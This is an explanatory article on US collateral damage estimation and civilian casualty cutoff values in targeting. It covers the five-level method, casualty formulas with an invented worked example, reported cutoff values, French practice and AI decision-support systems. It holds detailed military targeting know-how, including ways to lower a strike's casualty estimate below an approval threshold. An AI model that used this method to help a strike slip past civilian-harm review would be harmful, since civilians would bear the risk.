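# Collateral damage estimates and civilian casualty cutoff values in AI-assisted targeting

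## What are collateral damage estimates and casualty cutoff values?

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm that an attack will do to civilians and civilian objects near its target. Military staff prepare it, and where people are at risk it includes a casualty estimate, the expected number of civilian casualties. A casualty cutoff value is a limit on that number. If the expected casualties exceed it, the officer who would otherwise approve the strike must pass the decision to a higher authority. The full American term is non-combatant and civilian casualty cutoff value, or NCV. Most public documentation of both numbers comes from the United States.

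In a hypothetical case, an armed group keeps rockets in a town workshop next to a family house. A commander wants to destroy the workshop at night, and the staff first plan to use a large bomb. An analyst estimates that this would cause six civilian casualties, all of them in the house. The orders for the operation set the cutoff at five, so the commander cannot approve the plan and would have to refer it to a higher authority. The staff then try a smaller bomb with a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside the workshop. This lowers the estimate to two, so the commander has the authority to decide whether to approve the strike.

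The commander still has to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the workshop holds four rusted, unusable rockets, two casualties may be too many, even if that is within the cutoff. If it holds rockets that the group is about to launch at a city, and there is no less harmful way to stop them, a higher authority might lawfully accept six.

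### A forecast and a rule about approval

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction to all US forces, defines the estimate as an "approximate calculation of potential collateral damage" based on analysis before the attack. It separately defines the cutoff as the number of expected casualties above which a combatant command (one of the top-level US commands, such as the one for the Middle East) must forward the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules of engagement delegate the decision to someone else. An estimate equal to the cutoff does not trigger this requirement.

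The President and the Secretary of Defense set the thresholds for each operation. If they set none, the combatant commander may do so. In Afghanistan, the limit could also depend on whose aircraft carried out the strike. According to the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, US rules governed strikes by US aircraft and other rules governed strikes by allied aircraft. The Pentagon has since told Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, that a later revision of the instruction eliminated the use of cutoff values.

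The casualty estimate counts injured people as well as dead ones, so an estimate of six may mean six deaths or six injuries. It also covers people the military classes as non-combatants, such as medics, chaplains and prisoners of war. Whether a person is counted depends on a prior judgement about their status. Under the 2015 instruction, the count includes civilians inside a building with both military and civilian uses, people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into shielding a target, and shields whose status is unknown, but it excludes voluntary shields. In written answers to the journalist Charlie Savage, published as *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon said that someone who provides support services to an armed group without fighting generally counts as a non-combatant.

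Comparing the estimate with the cutoff shows only whether a commander followed orders about who may approve the strike, not whether the strike is lawful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell analysts and commanders not to treat the estimated values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They add that the methodology neither limits nor increases anyone's obligations under the law of war, and that it should not be the sole reason to delay firing on a legal target. The Pentagon told Savage that its standards for reducing civilian harm are often much stricter than the law.

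In use the separation is less tidy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the whole method to five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within the weapon's effects range?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian and non-combatant casualties will the attack cause?
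5. Is the harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does the decision need to go to a higher level of command?

The fifth question combines a legal test with an approval rule. The instruction's training tasks also have analysts explain how a "low" or "high" casualty result addresses proportionality, which comes close to treating the comparison with the cutoff value as part of the legal answer. Lawyers disagree about how much a number can count in judging proportionality.

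### The legal rules

The legal test is the rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

The proportionality rule judges a strike by the harm that planners could expect beforehand. An unforeseeable death therefore does not by itself make a strike disproportionate, and a reckless strike is not excused because it happened to do less harm than expected. The harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, in any combination, whereas a casualty estimate covers only people. The rule contains no figure. It requires a comparison between two unlike things, the expected harm and the military advantage, and neither the estimate nor the cutoff includes the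 military advantage.

Article 57 adds the duty of precaution. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it, and refrain from any attack whose expected harm would be excessive. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The article also requires effective advance warning where circumstances permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

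The duty to take precautions applies even to proportionate attacks. In the rocket case, six casualties might not be excessive, but if the smaller bomb would be just as effective and the staff could feasibly use it, using the large bomb would still violate Article 57. The result depends largely on the meaning of "feasible", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff interpret as whatever is practicable given the information reasonably available at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors.

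Several major military powers have not ratified the protocol. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The rules still bind these states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its legal casebook that the rules on the conduct of hostilities also exist in customary law, which applies in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The Swedish organisation Diakonia cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law for the duty of precaution. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff state the proportionality test in nearly the protocol's own words and call a failure to observe it a violation of the law of war.

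### The targeting cycle

US forces estimate collateral damage as part of a longer targeting process, which the Joint Staff divides into six phases, from setting objectives to assessing results. Political leaders and senior commanders first set the objectives and the rules of engagement. Intelligence staff then look for targets whose destruction would serve those objectives.

Intelligence agencies vet each candidate target by examining its identity, location, function and surrounding civilian objects, and by considering what intelligence would be lost by striking it. They then vote and give advice. During validation, which comes next, staff check the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Each combatant command also keeps a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship, which may lose that protection if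 the enemy uses them for military purposes.

Collateral damage estimates depend on positive identification (PID), which the Joint Staff define as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. In their 2009 version of the five questions, the first was "Can I PID the object I want to affect?" The 2015 revision changed it to whether anyone has established PID, because identification is not mainly the job of the analyst who estimates harm. The analyst confirms that others have done it and stops if they have not. An estimate of two casualties therefore assumes that the building to be struck is the right target.

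A weaponeer then chooses the weapon, fuze and delivery method, and the analyst estimates the harm from that choice, using up to five levels of increasingly detailed analysis. If the estimate is too high, the two discuss other options and the analyst runs it again. In the rocket case, this process lowered the estimate from six casualties to two. However, every restriction on the weapon or its delivery can raise the risk that the strike fails or that friendly forces come under fire.

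Military lawyers advise on both the target and the strike, but the public documents are vague about their role. The slides show an "effects and legal review" in the board that examines nominated targets, before staff estimate casualties. They do not show when a lawyer sees the final estimate. The commander is responsible for the proportionality analysis.

At approval, the commander's staff review the earlier steps and verify that the commander has the authority to order the strike. An estimate above the cutoff is labeled "CDE 5-High", which makes the target "sensitive" and sends the decision to the higher authority. A target with a low casualty estimate can also be sensitive for other reasons, such as the political consequences of a strike, a possible chemical release, or weapon effects that cross a border.

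Pilots, gun crews and other tactical units plan the details of the strike and carry it out while staff watch for changes. Afterwards, analysts assess what the weapon did, including any collateral damage it caused. This collateral damage assessment is the natural check on the forecast made before the strike, but it depends on what the attacker can see and chooses to investigate.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not require a formal collateral damage estimate for direct-fire weapons such as tank cannon, machine guns and most aircraft guns. The law of war still governs attacks with these weapons.

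### Strikes decided in minutes

The full routine suits planned strikes, which militaries call deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear during an operation and may soon disappear. The crew or command post has to find the target, fix its position, track it, decide whether to strike, carry out the strike and assess the result, perhaps within minutes.

Under the 2015 instruction, certified analysts in an operations centre carry out a formal estimate. When time is too short for one, a field estimate is typically made by forward observers, aircrew, or the controllers on the ground who direct aircraft onto targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "a degraded mode" that creates an opportunity for increased risk. A field estimate is usually spoken, and someone should write it down for later review. It uses the same reference tables as a formal estimate but normally excludes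 the more refined analysis of how blast affects buildings. At least one person in the approval chain must be a certified analyst.

A time-pressed strike therefore relies on a rougher estimate from people who also have other tasks. The estimate for a planned strike can instead become outdated before the attack. In the rocket case, relatives might arrive at the house the afternoon before, and the estimate of two expected casualties would no longer reflect who is there.

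### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Software can assist at nearly every point in this process. A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker information or recommendations. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish three functions of these systems: describing a situation by filtering and flagging information, predicting events such as enemy movements, and recommending actions, for instance by nominating targets. One system may perform any or all of these functions.

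Decision-support systems need not involve AI. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date them to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand. Developers now train many of them on data to recognise vehicles in video feeds or find patterns in intercepted calls. In 2009, the military's course on estimating collateral damage set aside four hours for a decision-support system, a software "wizard" that helped with the estimates.

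Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can contribute from target identification through to assessment. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the attack follows unless something interrupts it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. With casualty estimates, the danger can be that the software misses people. If it overlooked the family beside the workshop and showed zero expected casualties, the commander would approve the large bomb and the cutoff would have no effect.

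The boundary depends partly on how people use a system. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a person who relies too heavily on a decision-support system can end up passively approving its recommendations. The person still formally makes the decision, but it is hard to say how much of the judgement was theirs.

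### What is secret and what is public

Much of this subject is secret. The 2015 instruction was marked "not approved for public release", though a Pentagon website now hosts a redacted version. Defense Daily reports that its successor is classified. The tables of weapon effects are password-protected on a secret network, and governments rarely publish the rules of engagement that would contain current thresholds. A recent course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still lists the instruction series, the effects tables and a casualty estimation worksheet, so the basic method is evidently still in use, but the syllabus doesn't show what has changed within it.

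Older doctrine is the most reliable source that remains. Some of it became public only through litigation: Manes (2010), in *Manes Declaration Exhibits*, told a court that the Defense Department had disclosed the 2009 slides to the lawyers who sought records on drone strikes. Such documents establish what the rules were and how staff were supposed to apply them, but not what happened in a particular strike. Officials' answers to reporters are more recent, but outsiders can seldom check them. The public record on the software is even thinner, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer the likely uses of some military systems from partial information. Experiments can test how people respond to a displayed number, but usually without the pressure of a real strike. Accounts of current wars often depend on serving or former personnel who speak anonymously, and are more credible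 when several sources agree or a document supports them.

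## How is a collateral damage estimate produced?

The fullest public account of the American method is CJCSI 3160.01B, an instruction the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in December 2015. The first version, from February 2009, replaced a 2007 manual on estimating damage and casualties. The instruction has been revised at least twice since 2015, and neither of the known revisions appears to be public. In a syllabus for the course that trains analysts, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021) cite 3160.01C, dated April 2018, which Defense Daily describes as classified. A notice from 2024 cites 3160.01D, dated May 2021. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon says it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, so current practice may differ in detail from the 2015 text.

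The French military's joint centre for doctrine (CICDE, 2014) presents its estimation method as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. A Council of the European Union document (2015) includes a short annex on estimation methodology.

American analysts qualify in a five-day course, which requires a Secret clearance and includes 12 hours of practical exercises. They then need certification from the command where they will work, and must recertify if they make no estimates for a year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff designed the steps of an estimate to be simple and repeatable, so an analyst can follow them using reference tables and a worksheet, with or without software.

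### Five questions, five levels

The method has five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst marks an area around the target and checks whether it contains any civilian or otherwise protected object. If it doesn't, the result is normally "low" and the analysis stops. If it does, the result is "high", which means only that the analyst has to go on to a more detailed level, since a "high" result can be final only at Level 5.

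The levels cover the method's five basic questions in order. Level 1 covers the first two, whether someone has positively identified the target and whether there is anyone or anything to protect within range. Levels 2, 3 and 4 cover the third, whether a different weapon or method would spare them. Level 5 covers the fourth, the number of casualties, and part of the fifth. The fifth question includes a test of excessive harm and a part about higher command, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeat only the part about higher command in their appendix on Level 5.

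A low result comes with conditions on the weapon, which become stricter at each level. After a low result at Level 1, the commander may use almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. At Level 2 the choice narrows to precision-guided weapons. At Level 3 it narrows to a particular warhead, or one with a smaller radius, and at Level 4 the weapon usually needs a delay fuze as well. If a target has several aimpoints, the highest result among them applies to the whole target.

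### The radius and the hazard area

The analyst checks an area called the collateral hazard area. To draw it, the analyst looks up a distance, called the collateral effects radius, in a reference table and measures it outward from the aimpoint or the edge of the target. A technical group under the armed services' logistics commands produces the tables each year. It bases the radii on weapons tests, observations in combat and computer models, and rounds them up.

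Each radius has to cover both the weapon's effects and the chance that it lands in the wrong place. There are two reasons why it might. Delivery error arises because weapons do not land exactly where crews aim them. Target location error arises because the coordinates themselves may be slightly wrong. The Joint Chiefs of Staff express each error as a distance that should cover 90 percent of cases, and combine the two as a root sum square:

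total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If the delivery error is 6 metres and the target location error is 8 metres, the total error is √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. This is less than their sum of 14 metres because the two errors are seldom both large and in the same direction. If the weapon's harmful effects reach 40 metres, the collateral effects radius would be 50 metres, assuming that the tables add the total error to the reach of the effects. The Joint Chiefs state that the radius includes both, but they do not give the formula.

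The radius of a weapon's effects depends on how much risk the planners accept. At Levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a 10 percent probability of a wound serious enough to need treatment at a medical facility. The calculation assumes a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. Beyond the radius, that person's risk should be below 10 percent, so a low estimate can still leave some risk of serious injury.

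At Level 4, the threshold concerns damage to buildings, and the Joint Chiefs word it in two ways. One passage sets it at less than 1 percent "fractional structural damage" from blast, which limits how much of a building the blast may damage. Two others set it at less than a 1 percent probability of such damage, which limits the chance that the blast damages the building at all. It is unclear from the public text which wording is correct.

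The Joint Chiefs still treat injury to people as the main concern at Level 4. They use damage to buildings as a stand-in because they assume civilians are indoors, where collapsing structures and debris cause most injuries. They also require most weapons at this level to explode underground or inside the target building, so that the earth or the walls absorb the fragments.

### Levels 1 to 4

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call Level 1 the most important and complex step. After confirming the target's identification, the analyst outlines the target and checks that it is valid under the rules of engagement. The analyst then applies a single radius, large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the inventory, and searches that area for protected places and people. Sources for this search include the no-strike list and imagery. If the newest available image is more than 90 days old, the analyst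 must tell the commander about the added risk. The analyst may ignore a structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a building without a roof.

Some findings at Level 1 lead to a casualty estimate even if there is no house nearby. This happens when the target has both a military and a civilian function (dual-use), when people are being used there as involuntary human shields, or when the attack could release toxic or radioactive material or cause a flood. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency models the spread of toxic plumes, and the Naval Oceanographic Office assesses flooding from dams and raised canals. The analyst adds their casualty figures to the total. This extra estimate is optional if the hazard is a neighbouring chemical plant and the staff can keep the weapon's effects away from it, but the commander must still see a warning about the plant.

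Level 2 applies only to precision-guided weapons, so unguided bombs and artillery skip it. The analyst uses the largest radius for the whole class, with separate values for single warheads and cluster munitions, and does not yet have to choose a warhead.

At Level 3 the analyst considers a specific warhead and fuze. For guided weapons, the table gives one radius for explosions at the surface or in the air, where fragments are usually the main danger, and another for explosions underground or inside a solid building, where the main danger is debris. If an outdoor gathering place, such as a park or stadium, lies within the radius, a casualty estimate is required. Tents count as outdoor places because canvas stops few fragments.

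At Level 4 the analyst checks how neighbouring buildings are constructed, because a weapon can damage a weak building at a greater distance than a strong one. The analyst may base the result on the nearest building, on the weakest, or on each building separately. Assuming the weakest construction can raise the later casualty estimate, so the Joint Chiefs require analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander which assumptions they used. If the analyst can't tell how a building is constructed, they can use the table's average value for an "unknown" type. The Joint Chiefs exclude cluster munitions from this level and strongly discourage unguided bombs and artillery.

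### How a different weapon or fuze lowers the result

The simplest way to reduce the hazard area is to use a smaller warhead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also authorise five other techniques.

A delay fuze sets off the weapon after it has entered the ground or the target building, which contains most of the fragments. Debris thrown from the crater still poses some danger to people outside. A fuze that sets off the weapon in the air reduces blast damage to buildings but spreads fragments over anyone in the open. The Joint Chiefs recommend this type of fuze for artillery at Level 4, where they assume that civilians have taken cover indoors.

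The direction of attack can matter because most fragments and debris fly forward along the weapon's path. A crew can therefore choose a line of attack that does not point towards a house. For guided weapons, the direction is only a recommendation, and enemy air defences may make it impractical. Planners can also move the aimpoint to the far side of the target if the weapon will still have the intended effect there.

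The last technique is shielding. If another building, thick vegetation or high ground stands between the aimpoint and a house, the analyst may judge that it protects the house. The analyst then leaves the house and the people in it out of the casualty estimate.

### Level 5

When the first four levels cannot produce a low result, the analyst estimates casualties. The worksheet has a line for each affected building or outdoor place. The analyst multiplies its length, width and number of floors to find the total area, then estimates what fraction lies within the relevant radius, to the nearest 5 percent. For each place, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give this formula:

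casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. It comes from a table of building and outdoor place types, grouped by use, including several kinds of housing, schools, hospitals, shops, factories and stadiums. Each type has separate densities for day, night and "episodic" events such as religious holidays. Unless analysts have better local information, day runs from morning twilight to the end of evening twilight. The combatant commands are responsible for the tables in their regions, and set priorities for them with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Every density is blank in the public version of the table.

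The figures reflect assumptions about how people in a region normally use a type of building, not counts of the people in a particular house. The Joint Chiefs describe them as based on standard maximum densities. If observers have established the pattern of life at a particular house, the analyst may use their figure instead, but the estimate remains valid only while that information is kept up to date. For tents with no known pattern of life, analysts use the density for poor rural housing by default.

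The casualty factor is the fraction of the people present who are likely to become casualties, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. For outdoor places within the hazard area, it is 1.0, so the estimate treats everyone in the affected part as a casualty. For a building, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner zone of the hazard area, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer zone. In a passage about canals, the Joint Chiefs place the boundary between the two zones at half the radius. They do not explain why the lower value is 0.25.

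The part of a dual-use target inside the radius always has a factor of 1.0. Unless intelligence shows otherwise, the analyst counts everyone inside as a civilian or non-combatant.

The analyst adds up the lines separately for day, night and any episodic event, then adds to each total any human shields who remain at risk and any casualties from a plume or flood, and rounds up to the next whole number. Under the 2015 rules, the analyst finally compares these totals with the casualty cutoff value. If only some totals are within the cutoff, the result is still low, but with a restriction such as "Night attack only". The totals exclude passers-by whose presence nobody could predict.

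### A worked example

The workshop from the earlier hypothetical case can illustrate the arithmetic. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The family house next to the workshop measures 40 by 25 feet and has two floors, for a total area of 2,000 square feet. Every part of the house is between 30 and 40 metres from the aimpoint. The density table gives three people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. The workshop is purely military, and there are no other buildings nearby.

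The radius for the large bomb is 100 metres, so its inner zone extends to 50 metres and contains the whole house. The casualty factor is 1.0. At night the estimate is:

(2,000 ÷ 1,000) × 3 × 1.0 = 6

The smaller bomb, with a delay fuze, has a radius of 50 metres. Its inner zone ends at 25 metres, short of the house, so the factor falls to 0.25:

(2,000 ÷ 1,000) × 3 × 0.25 = 1.5, which the analyst rounds up to 2

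These are the estimates of six and two from the earlier case. The same house produces quite different numbers when the time or the assumed density changes:

| Time and assumed density per 1,000 sq ft | Large bomb | Smaller bomb with delay fuze |
|---|---:|---:|
| Day, 1 person | 2 | 1 |
| Night, 2 people | 4 | 1 |
| Night, 3 people | 6 | 2 |
| Night, 5 people | 10 | 3 |
| Family celebration, 20 people | 40 | 10 |

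With a cutoff of five, the commander could approve the large bomb at night if the density is two people per 1,000 square feet, but not if it is three. A difference of one person in a table that describes a whole type of housing therefore determines who may approve the strike. The large bomb is also within the cutoff by day, because the daytime density is based on most of the family being out. If they work at home, the estimate is too low unless someone has observed them and told the analyst.

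Distance can affect the estimate as much as density. If the nearest wall were 24 metres from the aimpoint instead of 30, part of the house would lie in the smaller bomb's inner zone. The casualty factor would rise to 1.0 and the night estimate would return to six, triple the figure at 30 metres, although the real danger to the family presumably rises more gradually. With the wall at 30 metres, a weapon with a 25-metre hazard radius would leave the house outside the hazard area, and the analysis would end at Level 4 with a low result and no casualty estimate.

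The estimate also depends on what the workshop is used for. Suppose it repairs cars for the town as well, which makes it a dual-use target. It has a floor area of 2,000 square feet and an assumed density of two people per 1,000 square feet by day and none at night. Without better intelligence, the analyst counts all four people assumed to be inside by day as civilian casualties. The daytime estimate for the large bomb rises from two to six. For the smaller bomb it is 4.5, which rounds up to five. Switching to the smaller bomb makes little difference by day, because most of the expected casualties are now inside the target.

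### Field estimates and moving targets

Field estimates normally omit Level 4, which can make them more cautious as well as rougher. Suppose the smaller bomb has a Level 3 radius of 60 metres and a Level 4 radius of 50 metres, and the house is 55 metres away. A formal analysis gives a high result at Level 3 and then a low one at Level 4. An air controller on the ground who is not allowed to use Level 4 would have only the high result and would need a casualty estimate, another weapon or a better moment to strike.

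If the target is moving, the estimate must use its distance from nearby buildings at the moment of the explosion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow analysts to draw the radius around the houses along the target's likely route instead of around the target. If the target will be outside all of these areas when the weapon explodes, the result is low for that level. The analyst has to allow a margin for the target's speed and possible turns, the weapon's time of flight, and any delay between clearance to strike and launch.

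## What does a casualty cutoff value do, and what values have been set?

A casualty cutoff value limits the number of expected civilian casualties an officer may approve alone, and someone with more authority can accept a higher number. The public record is fairly good for the United States up to 2018, when the Pentagon says it stopped using these values, but thin for the years since and for almost every other country.

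### From the estimate to the referral

Under the 2015 instruction, those who set an operation's cutoff, normally in its rules of engagement, can make it lower than the law of war requires. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe their method as a way to apply policy limits stricter than the law's, for example out of regard for a foreign partner. A cutoff of zero may therefore reflect relations with a host government more than anyone's view of what is proportionate.

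The result is "CDE 5-High" if the Level 5 estimates for day, night and any special event all exceed the cutoff. The target then goes through a procedure called Sensitive Target Approval and Review, which has its own instruction. The result applies only to the weapon and fuze the analyst examined, so the higher authority rules on a specific plan, and the staff need a new estimate if they later prefer a different bomb.

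When orders delegate the decision below the Secretary of Defense, there can be several cutoffs, set at successive levels of command. Defense Daily describes a chain of appeal that could run from the strike commander to the head of the air operations centre, then to the combatant commander, the Secretary of Defense and even the President. Suppose that a task force commander may accept up to 5 expected casualties and the combatant commander up to 15. In the rocket case, the decision to use the large bomb, with an estimate of six, would go to the combatant commander. A strike with an estimate of 16 would go to the Secretary.

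If an estimate exceeds the cutoff, the higher authority may approve the strike, refuse it or ask for a less harmful plan. A strike with an estimate within the cutoff still requires a proportionality judgement. The Joint Chiefs also warn that striking any target that needed a Level 5 analysis means accepting a "significant risk of collateral damage".

The labels can obscure that warning, because "low" at Level 5 means only that the estimate does not exceed the cutoff. A strike expected to cause 30 casualties is "CDE 5 Low" under a cutoff of 30, while a strike expected to cause one casualty is "CDE 5 High" under a cutoff of zero.

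Under a zero cutoff, any fraction of an expected casualty sends a strike to the higher authority, because analysts round up. In the rocket case, the smaller bomb by day gives a calculated figure of 0.5, which becomes one and requires referral. However, a strike that gets a low result at Levels 1 to 4 usually has no casualty estimate to compare with the cutoff, so the commander can approve it even though people just outside the hazard area still face some danger.

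Factors other than the cutoff can also send a decision up the chain of command. Higher headquarters may impose tighter rules that produce a high result at a lower casualty number. However, the Joint Chiefs state that their method does not limit a commander's right of self-defence, including when troops are in contact with the enemy.

### How the numbers began

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, gave Defense Daily an account of the idea's origin. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, he was running the cell that operated Predator drones. According to Gersten, an armed Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar with four people around him. The air commander wanted to strike, but a lawyer at the Florida headquarters of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, objected that the four might be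 civilians. Gersten said they were bodyguards and that his team had watched Omar for three days, but the commander held back and Omar escaped.

Several months later, Gersten said, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. He said the numbers were mainly meant to answer lawyers and others who questioned a commander's authority. If the President had already accepted a value of six and there were four people near the target, the lawyers could stand down and the commander could make the proportionality judgement. Before 2001, he said, commanders had made that judgement without a number, but drone video then let many people watch the same scene and gave them time to argue about it.

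This is one participant's memory, about twenty years after the event, but it matters because it comes from an insider and does not flatter the practice. In Gersten's account, the number was first used to let commanders act, and it was the lawyer who introduced restraint.

### Values reported for American operations

Defense Daily and Adams (2017), a military officer writing in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, both give a value of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Adams took the figure from an earlier legal article by another scholar and explained it by the low priority that commanders gave to central control of targeting in the opening phase of the war. Other accounts give 29. Both figures may describe the same rule, since if 30 were the first number that needed referral, 29 would be the most a commander could accept without it.

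Adams contrasts this with Afghanistan in 2009, where he gives a value of one. Within six years, the cutoff had fallen from 30 in another war to one in Afghanistan, with no change in the legal test. Approval in Afghanistan also moved to a higher level, from Central Command's headquarters until 2008 to the Secretary of Defense after 2009.

The campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014, is the best documented. Defense Daily reports that the value was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until officials relaxed the rules of engagement at the end of 2016. Gersten, who was by then deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the coalition task force, confirmed that "we ran zero for the longest time". The value varied with the target's importance. He said that a low-level commander typically had a value of zero and that Osama bin Laden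 had a value of 30.

Some strikes with expected civilian casualties went ahead even when the cutoff value was zero. In 2015 and 2016, Gersten would ask for a value of 14 or 15 for a particular operation. At first he called his superior, who eventually told him to go straight to Central Command, then headed by General Lloyd Austin, later the Secretary of Defense. Gersten recalled waking Austin at night to ask for a value of 15, and said that Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100".

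| Operation | Period | Reported value | Basis |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Invasion of Iraq | 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily; Adams, citing earlier scholarship |
| Afghanistan | 2009 | 1 | Adams, citing earlier scholarship |
| Islamic State, most targets | Until late 2016 | 0 | Defense Daily; Gersten |
| Islamic State, by special request | 2015–16 | 14 or 15 | Gersten |

These figures come from a trade newspaper, a law journal and a named former official, not from published orders. Their accounts agree where they overlap. The table does not show a simple trend, because a value for most targets in a theatre is a standing rule, while 14 or 15 was an exception for one operation.

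### The removal in 2018

The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, which drew little attention. In 2021 a spokesman, Mike Howard, said of cutoff values to Defense Daily, "we did not find them to be either effective or useful." The Pentagon also listed the removal among the lessons of the campaign against the Islamic State. It did not say what it had measured, or whether "effective" meant protecting civilians, speeding up approvals or winning battles.

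Critics of the cutoff gave several reasons, which do not fit together well. Gersten argued that a number fixed in advance cannot allow for the confusion and split-second timing of combat. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who directed the air operations centre at the start of the Afghan war, objected specifically to a cutoff of zero. He said it went far beyond what international law requires and prolonged the war, which gave the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

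Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the Pentagon in 2003 and later became military adviser to the Dutch peace organisation PAX, had nearly the opposite concern. He thought the cutoff served little purpose because the military did not check its casualty estimates against the real toll, and that a limit on unreliable estimates protects nobody. A higher cutoff could address Deptula's complaint and better estimates could address Garlasco's, so neither complaint is obviously a reason to have no cutoff.

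In the 2015 text, the cutoff separates "5 Low" from "5 High". Now that it has been removed, some other rule must decide which strikes go to a higher authority, and the public does not know what that rule is. Individual operations may still have a cutoff, because a President or Secretary of Defense could set one in the rules of engagement, which are normally secret.

Garlasco said that a broader practice called civilian harm mitigation had replaced the cutoff. It includes training, hiring staff who specialise in reducing harm, tracking and investigating casualties, paying victims, and drawing lessons for later operations. Most of those measures work before or after the decision to strike. Sarah Holewinski, then head of Human Rights Watch's Washington office, criticised the policy that the Pentagon was drafting in 2021 for the same reason. She expected it to deal mainly with investigations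 and payments, and said that none of that "goes to real protection".

In June 2021, it was still open whether that policy would restore the cutoff or introduce a measure without a number. No public document shows that the Pentagon has since restored the cutoff, or how commanders now decide which strikes to refer.

### French and allied practice

French doctrine sends harder decisions to higher authorities without specifying a number of casualties. CICDE uses the same five levels as the United States and calls its method "totally interoperable" with the American and NATO one, but it ties each level to a rank of decision-maker. The authority assigned to a level may approve a strike that meets all of that level's conditions. If the strike fails any of them, both the analysis and the decision move up to the next level.

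The accepted risk to civilians stays constant from Level 1 to Level 4. National military leaders set it for the theatre, and CICDE gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples. These levels differ in how tightly the weapon must be controlled to stay within that risk. At Level 5 the risk is no longer constant, and CICDE tells the decision-maker to expect collateral damage. Some targets with both military and civilian uses always go to the highest level, as do targets whose destruction could release dangerous substances or cause lasting environmental harm.

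In the rocket case, both bombs need a Level 5 analysis. The American rule of 2015 treats them differently because the estimate of six casualties exceeds the cutoff of five and the estimate of two does not. The French rule would send both to the authority for Level 5. The French approach removes the temptation to treat a number as an allowance, but it is less sensitive to the number of expected casualties. Unless other orders add a distinction, a strike expected to cause two casualties needs the same rank of approval as one expected to cause forty. CICDE does say that the authority for special targets must be senior enough for the risk to civilians, but it does not publish the ranks.

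The doctrine dates from July 2014, so French practice may have changed.

NATO and Britain do not appear to have published a comparable statement about a casualty cutoff. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, reports that other Western allies used cutoff values in coalition operations, including the campaign against the Islamic State, but does not give the values. It also cites reports of a cutoff in Israeli operations in Gaza.

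### Restraint or permission

The argument for a cutoff is that it makes people stop and think. Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, called it a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about which casualties are acceptable in a new theatre. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian harm, said that commanders who fight from the air are often too far removed from the people below. With a cutoff in place, they have to consider those people.

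Woods also told Defense Daily that strong evidence links lower cutoffs to less civilian harm, and cited the battle of Mosul as an example of harm getting out of control. The article does not include the data. Even with good data, the effect of the cutoffs would be hard to isolate, because the relaxed rules of late 2016 coincided with the battle for a large, crowded city. Either or both could have increased civilian deaths.

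The argument has a limit, because even a cutoff of zero cannot stop a strike over civilians whom the estimate misses. On 17 March 2017, in one of the worst strikes of that battle, a US aircraft bombed a building in west Mosul to kill two snipers. More than 100 civilians died, according to the Pentagon, because the bomb set off explosives that the Islamic State had planted. The commander who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused if he had known.

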